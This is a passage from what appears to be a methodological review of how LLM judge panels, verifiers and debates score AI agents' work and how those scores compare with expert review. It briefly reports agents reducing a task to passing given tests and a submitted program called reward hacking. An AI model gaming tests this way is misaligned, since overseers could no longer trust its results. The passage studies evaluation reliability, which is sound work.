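The sceptic cannot block a claim that the other two agents accept, because the claim passes under the first rule before the veto applies. With three agents, the veto can matter only if at least one of them has neither accepted nor rejected the claim. For the sceptic to overrule the majority, the veto must come before the vote.

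Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six public data sets. The panel's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on VitaminC, a test with subtly edited facts, and 4.4 points lower on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The panel had one other reliable gain, of 2 points, and the remaining three differences were inconclusive. The comparison does not isolate the effect of debate, because the panel also used a different model. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel's accuracy on VitaminC was 1.3 points lower.

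The panel's second round mostly repeated the arguments of the first. The panel differed from the single model most in how strict it was. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved text, it caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported answers but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. On VitaminC, it accepted 18 points more of the supported claims, with little change on the others. When the panel and the single model disagreed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on RAGTruth but only 29.6% of the time on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims. The panel's changes on WiCE therefore did more harm than good, since most of them were wrong.

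The advocate's and the domain expert's errors were correlated at 0.86, so the two were close to a single vote, yet together they formed a majority. Moving the sceptic's veto ahead of the vote might not have helped. Ji tried seven rewritten sets of prompts on 120 new claims, and the panel misjudged 49 of them under the original prompts and every rewrite. In 40 of those 49, the panel rejected a claim that the text supported. A stronger veto cannot correct that kind of error and can add more.

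The best rewrite of the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The new instructions were to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. The original panel had abstained on all seven claims that the rewrite corrected, so the improvement came from a new rule for "unknown" and required no new evidence. Some of the gain may be luck, since this was the best of seven attempts, although the gain was similar in a second test.

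### Inspecting only the high scores

A cheaper design checks only scores that look too good. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *OmniStepBench*, a benchmark with 9,218 runs by 42 models. The judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored each run from the final files and a summary of the trajectory. Fixed rules then flagged suspicious credit, such as points for an empty output. For each flagged score, Claude Opus 4.6 received the full trajectory, the files, the rubric, and the judge's score and reasons. If Claude found the score unsupported as a whole, the task score became zero; otherwise the original score stood.

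The pass removed 143 scores. In 86 cases the agent had been stuck in a loop, and in 20 the judge had treated tool calls that never ran as real. The 12 models that ran locally on a single graphics card accounted for 124 of the removed scores, including all 106 of these. Without the pass, the judge's errors would have inflated these models' scores relative to those of the 30 commercial models.

The checker must show that a score is wrong to remove it, and if there is doubt, the score stays unchanged. It cannot lower an inflated 0.8 to a fair 0.5, and it never examines scores that the rules did not flag or work that the judge marked down unfairly. The 143 removals therefore count only the errors the checker found and do not show how many the judge made in total.

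*PReMISE* hides the judge's score from its verifier. This prevents the verifier from simply deferring to the score, but it also means the verifier cannot test the judge's reasons. *PReMISE* then uses the verifier's findings to rewrite the rubric. With the rewritten rubric, 36.0% of deliberately exploitative responses both received a high score and were confirmed as exploits by the verifier, down from 46.4%. Rewriting the rubric corrects the cause of an error as well as the individual score, but the improvement depends on the verifier being right.

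### A verifier that runs tests and records the evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a checker that inspects the finished work and runs tests on it. Six model roles do the work in several steps:

1. An extractor turns the agent's record and final answer into separate claims before anyone has run a test.
2. A compiler writes the requirements for the final result from the task and basic information about the starting state. It does not see the agent's account, so the agent cannot reduce the task to something easier, such as passing the tests it was given.
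3. A critic looks for a case in which every requirement holds but the result is wrong, or the result is right but a requirement fails. The compiler revises the requirements in response.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test was adequate and properly run.
5. Ordinary code combines the findings into a verdict and saves them in a certificate that others can inspect and replay.

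The final result passes only if evidence from the delivered files or system supports it, since the agent's log alone is not enough. To refute the result, the checker needs a decisive test, not just a weaker sign of trouble. If the checker cannot run a necessary test, the verdict is at best "partial". If a test crashes or a review fails, the verdict is "unverified", unless another test has decisively refuted the result.

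The researchers used the system to pick the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system chose a successful attempt in 30 of the 36. A scorer that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but read only the transcripts did so in 24, and the same scorer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in about 28. This way of counting successes was somewhat generous, because a task counted if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, and a short scale of verdicts makes ties likely.

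The six misses show how a check can fail even when it runs real tests. In two, the verifier accepted a bad result because it had tested the work against data the agent had produced. In two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. It rejected one correct video script for importing `sys`, a standard part of Python, because the task mentioned only three other libraries. In the last two, the verifier could not run the decisive test.

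The checker also refuted a correct attempt at another task because no version number appeared in the log. The log was damaged at that point, so the missing line was not evidence that the attempt had failed. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took the damage into account but still made the `sys` error.

Some refutations were more accurate than the benchmark's verdict. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the submitted program returned a vector that didn't satisfy the task's equation. The benchmark had checked correctness on just one ordinary random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, though it may have been a numerical bug. The comparison treats the benchmark's label as correct, so a checker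 loses credit for finding the failure.

### What to do with "unknown"

In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) prompt a model to act as a "skeptical falsification auditor" and not to accept an agent's claims as proof. The model must cite specific support to mark a criterion "satisfied" and a specific counterexample to mark it "violated". Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown". If the model cites no valid evidence, software changes its verdict to "unknown".

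The model's probabilities for the three verdicts then adjust a starting score for the criterion:

log-odds of new score = log-odds of starting score + w × ln(P(satisfied) / P(violated))

The weight w is close to 1 for a confident verdict backed by evidence and 0 for a verdict without evidence. Suppose the starting score is 0.5 and the model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for satisfied, violated and unknown. The weight is then 0.61 and the new score is 0.85. Without a valid citation, the score would stay at 0.5. The whole answer's score is the product of the scores for its required criteria, so three criteria at 0.85 give 0.61, but two at 0.85 and one unresolved at 0.5 give 0.36. An "unknown" verdict therefore makes the answer less likely to win, although it doesn't count as a fail.

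Tomihari and Ichikawa used the findings to generate repaired answers as well as to choose among existing ones. Their method was more accurate than choosing from a fixed set in 9 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 3. The largest gain was 4 points. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Much of this may come from the repairs. With the Gemma 4 31B model, the method solved 18 of 117 programming problems for which all five original answers were wrong, which checking alone could not have done. On problems where some of the original answers were right and others wrong, it solved four fewer than the simpler method with Gemma and four more with Qwen3-32B. These results give little evidence that the auditor was better at recognising correct work.

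Other evaluations treat "unknown" as a failure. In *ShellBench* (2026), an output passes only if every criterion passes, and a single ambiguous criterion keeps it from passing. This rule is harsh when rubrics are long. If each of ten criteria has an independent 3% chance of remaining unresolved, about 26% of flawless outputs will not pass.

Requiring evidence for every favourable verdict has a similar effect. *Reveree* (2026) had an LLM judge decide which stages of understanding an agent had reached while reverse-engineering software, and the judge had to cite part of the trajectory each time. It agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 verdicts and was too conservative in six of the seven disagreements. The sample covers only 15 runs, but one would expect this pattern when the burden of proof is on the agent. Placing the burden there may be right when deciding whether to release an agent.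 For a ranking, letting the panel's verdict stand until the checker disproves it is fairer to agents whose good work is hard to document.

### Debate between raters

Debate also exposes verdicts to criticism, but it can destroy information that a checking pass needs. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct. After a blind vote, each model saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasons, then voted again. The main results cover the 291 solutions for which all the models gave readable answers in every round. These solutions were easier than average because the models gave unreadable answers more often on contested code.

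One round of debate raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and 16 of those had split votes that could have prompted a closer look. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 solutions, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

Shu then tested the parts of the debate separately on 280 solutions. Asking the models to reconsider without seeing the other verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the other verdicts without reasons brought this to 91.5%, so the reasons contributed little. When Shu replaced the other verdicts with random ones, about 90% of the models' changes followed the random majority.

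A test result has little influence if it counts as just another vote. Shu ran each solution on a fifth of the benchmark's tests and substituted the result for one model's vote, trying each of the seven models in turn. This changed 8 of 2,037 outcomes before the debate, all for the better, and none after it. With seven voters, replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the count is 4 to 3, and the debate had eliminated nearly all such cases.

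A checker should therefore examine the blind votes, and decisive evidence should be able to overrule the majority. A single failed test proves that code is incorrect, at least by the benchmark's definition, whereas code that passes a fifth of the tests may still be wrong. A rule that let only failed tests overrule the panel could not have introduced an error here.

Other studies also give little reason to expect debate alone to improve accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), every debate was 0.69% to 3.29% less accurate than its strongest member judging alone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, using a model in which agents update their beliefs by counting one another's answers and their average accuracy is not expected to change from one round to the next. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges with a sound starting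 belief gained 4.0 to 7.9 points of accuracy after debate, while those with a mistaken one lost 1.7 to 12.6 points. Only 4 of these 14 changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

It is also hard to tell from a debate when the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the majority of three models was right 74.3% of the time, and siding with the minority whenever it was right would have raised accuracy to 84.3%. Shu reports that when an LLM read the full debates and overruled the majority, only 42.7% of its changes were right, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

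### Scale's debate-based checker

Scale, a company that supplies training data, reports much better results from debate. Its checker looks for wrong answers to very difficult questions. Two models first solve the question independently. If they disagree with each other or with the submitted answer, they debate, and a third model gives the verdict. On Scale's own expert-written questions, this system caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model using its maximum reasoning budget.

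The system also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct answers, up 29 percentage points on average across Scale's tests. Half of the answers in those tests were wrong, which makes this problem look smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Raising the detection rate from 23% to 82% would catch 59 more of them, but a 29-point rise in false alarms would flag 261 more correct answers. At these rates, the system makes fewer errors overall than the single model only if more than about a third of the answers are wrong. Scale considers the extra false alarms worthwhile because its priority is keeping wrong answers out of the data it sells. The same system would be a poor choice if every flag automatically lowered an agent's score.

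It is also unclear how much the debate contributed, because Scale did not report results for independent solving without debate. Some of the effect may come from using three models instead of one, or from solving the question independently, which gives the checker a kind of new evidence: an answer to compare with the submitted one.

### Evidence, computation or argument

A checking pass can help by finding new evidence, by using more computation, or by making arguments that draw attention to something the raters overlooked. The third explanation has the weakest support. In Shu's controls, reasons added little beyond the effect of a second look, and Ji's agents rarely added anything new in the second round.

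The case for having the checker gather new evidence is stronger. The eigenvalue program looked correct until the verifier ran it on the right matrix. In the study by Setia and colleagues, a judge that inspected the system caught harm that a trajectory judge had missed. A study by You and colleagues compared five judges with checking processes on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better response. Only TIR-Judge, which can run code, clearly beat reasoning models without such a process, scoring 83.7% against 73.9% for the best of them. The base models differed, so running code may not explain the whole gap.

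It is difficult to rule out extra computation as an explanation for these results. Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check an attempt that took about three minutes to produce, while the transcript scorer's comparisons take seconds. Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier's findings while it worked, and it completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63. But the agent had to keep working when it tried to stop without a certificate, and the running time rose about tenfold. The researchers leave comparisons with equal computation, and tests that remove one component at a time, to future work.

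Whether a checking pass brings a panel's scores for agents closer to expert judgment is largely untested. A direct test would give the same panel four treatments: no pass, an equal amount of extra voting, a sceptic with the same evidence, and a sceptic with tools. Experts would then judge the results. None of the four main studies did this for agent work. Ji used public labels and changed the model along with the method. Sun and colleagues relied on the benchmark's tests, and Tomihari and Ichikawa on tests and answer keys. Scale had expert labels for some of its data, but it judged answers to questions and compared its system with a single model.

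A team can measure whether the pass makes its own panel more accurate by having experts judge only the verdicts the pass changed, since the others are equally right or wrong with and without it. In the invented data, the pass changed 8 verdicts, 5 for the better and 3 for the worse, which could easily be chance. At the same ratio, a team would need about 70 changed verdicts, from roughly 900 panel verdicts, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

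## Testing the scores against expert reviewers

A panel's measured agreement with experts rises if the sample contains mostly easy cases, if the experts know what the panel decided, or if the team tuned its prompts on the same items. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) sets out a protocol that guards against most of these problems. Four agents answer clinical questions from recent Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical studies systematically, and physicians will grade 52 of the answers. No physician had graded any when Gumus published the protocol, so it doesn't yet show how reliable the LLM judges are.

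### Designing the comparison

The experts should be the people whose judgment the panel is meant to replace, such as physicians for clinical answers or experienced engineers for code changes. Labels from a model are a poor substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore with that model's labels.

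Next, the team draws a sample that covers different tasks, agents and score levels. Gumus took 13 questions, spread evenly from low-scoring to high-scoring, and included all four agents' answers to each. A purely random sample of a strong agent's work might contain hardly any failures, so the team would learn little about whether the panel catches them. A team that deliberately includes more failures than occur in normal use has to reweight the results to match the normal mix, as Im did with the customer-service episodes.

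A sample can also be smaller than it looks if it contains duplicates. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) reports that an annotator labelled 108 answers from agents that should have declined to answer. Only 23 of the texts were distinct, so the annotator made only 23 separate judgments.

The experts should not know which agent produced an output or how the panel scored it. Gumus's physicians will see the same information as the LLM judges: the question, the answer, the list of retrieved sources and the criteria. Gumus also fixed the analysis in advance and recorded a cryptographic hash of every answer, so that nobody can later choose the most favorable statistic or replace a bad answer without being noticed.

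At least two experts should grade some of the items independently. Gumus would treat a comparison with a single physician as a pilot. The team should save the individual verdicts before the experts discuss their disagreements, because they show how much qualified people agree. The team should then compare the panel's scores with the verdicts the experts settle on.

Finally, the items used for tuning must stay separate from those used for testing. A team that rewrites a criterion after seeing where the panel and the experts disagree will get better agreement on those items, but not necessarily on others. Assigning whole tasks to one set or the other is safer, because outputs from the same task share its peculiarities. Gumus's judges will grade the answers with the final rubric before anyone opens the physicians' files. However, under the protocol, the judge that agrees better with the physicians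 on those 52 answers then becomes the primary one. Its agreement figure will therefore probably be slightly too high, although Gumus plans to publish both judges' results.

### The expert ceiling

Agreement of 85% between an LLM panel and experts is poor if the experts agree with one another on 98% of the items, and very good if they agree on 80%. In MedHELM, a medical benchmark that Gumus cites, the correlation between an LLM panel and clinicians was only 0.47, but the correlation between clinicians was even lower, at 0.43.

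The two figures must measure the same thing. Suppose that in the invented data set, each expert working alone matches the settled verdict on 92 of the 100 decisions, while the panel matches it on 89. If their errors are independent, two experts agree with each other on about 85%. Someone who compared this with the panel's 89% would conclude that the panel was better than the experts, even though every expert was more accurate. There are two fair comparisons:

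| Invented data | Panel | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the settled verdict | 89% | 92% |
| Agreement with another individual expert | 83% | 85% |

Even the first row slightly favours the experts if they helped decide the reference verdicts, because each expert is then compared partly with their own opinion. Comparing each expert with a reference that excludes their opinion removes this advantage.

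Low agreement between experts can also mean that the rubric is unclear. If two physicians regularly disagree on whether an answer "adequately covers harms", no panel can match both of them, and the team should clarify that criterion before testing more raters.

### Which measure answers which question

When nearly all criteria are met, Cohen's kappa can be low even though the panel and the experts rarely disagree. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that keeps the structure of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

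chance agreement for AC1 = 2m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of "met" verdicts, averaged over the panel and the experts. The next table applies both measures to the invented panel, first on the original data and then on a stronger agent that truly meets 95 of 100 criteria. The panel's sensitivity stays at 0.95 and its specificity at 0.80. The last row shows a rater that marks every criterion as met, whatever the work.

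| Invented data | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 60 of 100 criteria truly met | 89% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Panel, 95 of 100 truly met | 94% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Passes everything, 95 of 100 truly met | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Kappa drops from 0.77 to 0.55 even though the panel is just as good at recognising met and unmet criteria as before. AC1 avoids that drop, but it is higher for the rater that passes everything than for the panel. AC1 measures how often two raters agree when one verdict dominates, and doesn't test whether a rater can find failures.

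Macro-F1 is better at exposing the careless rater. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of decisions on which both sides gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two sides gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a rater that never gives one of the verdicts can't score above 0.5. Gumus plans to report all four measures. Sensitivity and specificity should accompany them.

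The choice between kappa and AC1 matters less when neither verdict is much more common than the other. Gumus compared two LLM judges on 1,772 decisions. They agreed on 89.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.793 and an AC1 of 0.801.

Graded scores need other measures:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the panel and the experts choose the same or a nearby grade? | Weighted kappa |
| Do they put the outputs in the same order? | Rank correlation |
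| Is the panel too generous or too strict on average? | Mean error (panel minus experts) |
| How far off is a typical score? | Mean absolute error |

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, if the expert gives a 5, the penalty for a panel score of 1 is 16 times the penalty for a panel score of 4.

A panel can do well on rank correlation and badly on mean error, or the reverse. Suppose experts score four reports 50, 60, 70 and 80. A panel that gives 65, 75, 85 and 95 has a perfect rank correlation, but its mean error is 15 points. A second panel gives 60, 50, 80 and 70. Its mean error is zero because its errors cancel out, but its rank correlation is only 0.6. The first panel can help choose the best report, but it would pass too many reports if the team required a minimum score.

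The team also has to decide whether to measure agreement on individual criteria, whole outputs or the ranking of agents. In Gumus's main test, the two LLM judges agreed on 94% of 8,047 criterion decisions. Yet one judge's scores didn't reliably separate any two agents, while the other's separated three pairs. The difference came largely from one criterion, a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. On a smaller set of answers, one judge imposed the penalty in 43% of cases and the other in 1%. Without this criterion, neither judge's scores reliably separated any pair in the main test. The problem is obvious when agreement is calculated separately for each criterion, but an average over all criteria would have hidden it.

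Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that scores can be misleading even when agreement with experts is high. If a panel agrees with experts on 89% of decisions and all its errors go in the same direction, its score is 11 points too high or too low. In the worst case, the panel could overrate one agent and underrate another, ranking them in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 22 points.

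A judge weaker than the agents can even reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Agent A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and agent B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. If we score the agents against the judge's answers, A gets 95 and B gets 90, because each additional correct answer contradicts the judge. This applies when the judge relies on its own solution, which is another reason to include correct answers in the rubric.

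### How much a small sample can show

Bhowmik checked an LLM judge by hand on 24 answers before using it to grade an agent with long-term memory. The judge matched the hand grades on 23 of them, a kappa of 0.909. The exact 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from 79% to 99.9%, so the judge could plausibly be wrong on as many as one answer in five. All 24 answers came from a single conversation, so they are weak evidence of how the judge would do on others.

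Bhowmik argues that the judge's errors matter less in this study because the same judge grades the conditions being compared, so errors unrelated to the condition cancel out. That is reasonable for comparing conditions, but it would not help a team that needs to know whether one agent meets a fixed standard.

With 100 decisions, the invented panel's agreement of 89% has an exact confidence interval from 81% to 94%. Its specificity is much less certain because only 40 of the criteria are truly unmet. The panel failed 32 of those, or 80%, with an interval from 64% to 91%. A team that worries mainly about false passes should therefore plan its sample around the number of unmet criteria, not the total number of decisions.

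These intervals assume that decisions are independent, but decisions on twenty criteria for the same report are not, since one misread table can affect several of them. Gumus deals with this by resampling whole Cochrane reviews, with all their questions and answers, when calculating intervals. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges also adds error, which scoring more items doesn't remove. If two panels give an agent 60% and 70%, scoring another thousand outputs with one of them will not show which is right.

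### The alternative annotator test

Agreement measures don't come with a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the question "Is a kappa of 0.6 enough?" with "Does the LLM represent the group of annotators about as well as one of its members does?" The LLM can be a single rater, and the same calculation works for the combined verdict of a panel. The test has five steps:

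1. At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The LLM labels the same items.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For every item, the evaluator counts how many of the remaining people agree with the LLM and how many agree with the person left out.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
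4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of LLM labels.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and the evaluator leaves out expert A. The LLM does better than A on 7 items, A does better on 12, and they tie on 81. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 0.88 and A's is 0.93. The LLM has to exceed A's share minus ε. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.73, and the LLM exceeds it by a statistically significant margin. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.83, and the LLM's margin is not statistically significant with only 100 items, so the choice of ε can change the conclusion.

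Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value is highest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. But this makes the test most lenient for expert work, where errors often do the most harm. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them, and mention the harm from mistakes as one consideration. The choice of ε has a large effect on the results, since almost every model they examined passed on almost every data set with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05.

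The test treats the group's collective opinion as the best available substitute for the truth. A team could make an LLM look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so reports of the test should always include how much the annotators agreed with each other. The test can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In one set of summary ratings, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. An LLM that always gave the top score would pass, because it would nearly always tie with the experts. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

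They tried six models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation on ten data sets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. With plain instructions and no examples, at least one passed on all seven sets labelled by crowd workers or skilled annotators, but on only one of the three labelled by experts, even though the allowance for experts was more generous. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features such as the number of colours but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Teams should therefore test different kinds of criteria separately.

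If only one expert is available, the evaluator can test whether the LLM's scores or those of non-experts are closer to the expert's. This shows whether the LLM is a better assistant than the non-experts, but not whether it could replace a second expert.

The original test requires each person to label enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the individual tests had too little data to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the LLM's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The LLM passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale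 where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the test must rule out agreement below 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 current and older models on 20 data sets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. About 100 items were often enough. One data set of images had reliable correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

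The test is meaningful only if the human annotators agree with each other to some extent. In simulations, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. No test of this kind can detect an error that the LLM shares with the annotators. If a confident but wrong report impresses both the experts and the LLM rater, the rater will look like an excellent replacement for the experts. The data sets in both studies consist mostly of short texts, images and recordings, so passing the test on them would not show that a model can assess a long agent trajectory.

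### Correcting a panel's score

A panel doesn't have to be unbiased if the team knows how biased it is. The share of criteria that a panel passes has two parts, the met criteria that it recognises and the unmet criteria that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

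true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented data, the correction gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The checking pass that challenged only passing verdicts lowered the reported score to 57%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.925. The corrected score is then (0.57 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.495 / 0.825, also 0.60.

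The result is exact here only because the error rates come from the same 100 decisions. The correction becomes useful when the team applies these rates to new work. If the panel gives another agent 35%, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. This estimate is uncertain because the specificity of 0.80 is based on only 40 unmet criteria and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.91. With a specificity of 0.64, the corrected score would be slightly below zero, and with 0.91 it would be 30%.

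The correction is too unreliable to use when the denominator is small. For raters like those in AICET's study, which recognised about 96% of correct feedback and caught at most 25% of incorrect feedback, the denominator is only about 0.21. An error of 2 points in the observed rate would shift the corrected score by almost 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also found failures when this quantity was low.

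The same study tested correcting two models' scores with a single set of estimated error rates. In some cases, the correction substantially exaggerated the difference between the models. In others, the comparison was accurate only because the errors for the two models happened to cancel out. Real raters can be more lenient with one agent than with another, as the GPT-4o rater in Lù and colleagues' study was, so each agent needs its own labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and can use separate rates for groups of outputs that are easier or harder to judge.

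### Prediction-powered inference and its limit

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the panel's average on a large number of outputs and adds the average difference between experts and panel on a small labelled sample:

corrected score = panel's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (expert − panel) on the labelled outputs

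Suppose the invented panel has scored another 10,000 of the same agent's decisions, with an average of 65%. On the 100 labelled decisions, the experts' average is 5 points lower than the panel's, so the corrected score is 60%. This estimate is correct on average, whatever errors the panel makes, as long as the labelled decisions are a random sample of that agent's work.

The benefit is greater precision. Using only the 100 expert verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 9.6 points. Adding the panel's scores reduces it to about 6.5. An improved version gives the panel less influence when its verdicts say little about the experts'. The best it can achieve depends on ρ, the correlation between the panel's and the experts' verdicts. With unlimited panel scores, each expert label is worth

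1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the panel. In the invented data ρ is 0.77, so 100 expert labels are worth up to 246.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this gain is limited for strong agents. If the panel agrees with the experts on at least half of the decisions, but its agreement rate is no higher than the agent's accuracy, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Adding the panel's scores then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels, however many outputs the panel scores. The result covers every unbiased method that uses only pass/fail scores and a random labelled sample.

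The same invented panel illustrates the limit. Its sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95 and 0.80 in every row.

| Criteria the agent truly meets (invented) | Panel's agreement with experts | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 246 |
| 90% | 94% | 186 |
| 95% | 94% | 150 |

The proof applies to the last row, where the panel agrees with the experts slightly less often than the agent succeeds. This means the panel makes more mistakes than the agent, so its few correct "not met" verdicts are hard to distinguish from its incorrect ones. The panel agrees with the experts more often than in the first row but saves less work. A rater that failed 5% of this agent's criteria at random would report the right score and agree with the experts on about 90% of decisions, but it would save no expert labels.

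In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, adding a judge's pass/fail scores was worth less than doubling the number of labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give its confidence as a probability helped somewhat. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain was rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra labels.

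The limit is less strict if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, expert labels can be worth up to four times as much, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20 times. Judging may be easier for many agent tasks, since running a program to see whether it crashes is easier than writing it. A checking pass with tools could therefore save expert time in addition to correcting verdicts, although these experiments did not test one.

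### Sending uncertain cases to people

A team can have experts decide the cases the panel is most likely to get wrong, rather than correcting only the average. Suppose the invented panel marks 20 of its 100 decisions as uncertain, and these include 7 of its 11 errors. If experts decide those 20, agreement rises from 89% to 96%. If they reviewed 20 random decisions instead, they would correct about two errors and raise agreement to 91%.

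*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), develops this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. Judges give a verdict only if they are confident enough, with the aim that people would agree with at least a chosen share of those verdicts. The guarantee depends on a sample that people have labelled. The team looks for a confidence threshold above which agreement in the sample is so high that it would be unlikely if the true rate were below the target. To support a claim of at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence, for example, people can disagree with at most 4 of 100 accepted verdicts. If the team tries many thresholds, it has to use a stricter test, because one may pass by chance.

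Such a guarantee of agreement assumes that future cases resemble the labelled sample. A new agent, a revised rubric or a different mix of tasks can invalidate it. It also applies to accepted verdicts on average, so agreement on a rare but important criterion could be much lower. The guarantee covers agreement with the people who labelled the sample, so it is only as valuable as their judgment.

Dorner and colleagues also warn that leaving out the cases where judges abstain distorts the scores if judges abstain more often on the work of weak agents than strong ones, or the reverse. In the invented data, 55 of the 80 criteria that were not uncertain are met. If experts find that only 5 of the 20 uncertain criteria are met, the true score is 60%, but an evaluator who left those 20 out would get 69%, even if every verdict was correct. The experts' decisions on the uncertain cases therefore have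 to count towards the final score.

In practice, a team could send a decision to an expert if

- the raters disagree, or the checking pass contradicts them
- the checking pass could not obtain the evidence it needed
- the criterion could change whether the whole output passes.

Experts should also review a random sample of the remaining decisions, including unanimous ones, because all the raters may have made the same mistake. If they review one in ten, the team should count each reviewed decision as ten when estimating how many errors are left. The team should record which criteria cause the most referrals. If most come from one criterion, like the penalty for irrelevant sources in Gumus's study, the experts should first agree on what it means, because deciding the cases one by one wouldn't fix the cause.

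## How closely such scores have matched expert review

Published comparisons of LLM raters with experts report correlations from 0.52 to 0.96 and agreement from 66% to 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tasks, the experts and the measures. Of the six comparisons below, three tested panels and three tested single judges. None used a checking pass, so the results apply only to unchecked scores.

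### Panels that scored agents' work

Research agents in finance write long reports on questions such as why a company's profit fell. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten commercial products on 104 questions from real users, and had models write yes/no criteria for each question. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, judged a sample of 4,052 items, each consisting of one criterion applied to one report. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview judged the same sample.

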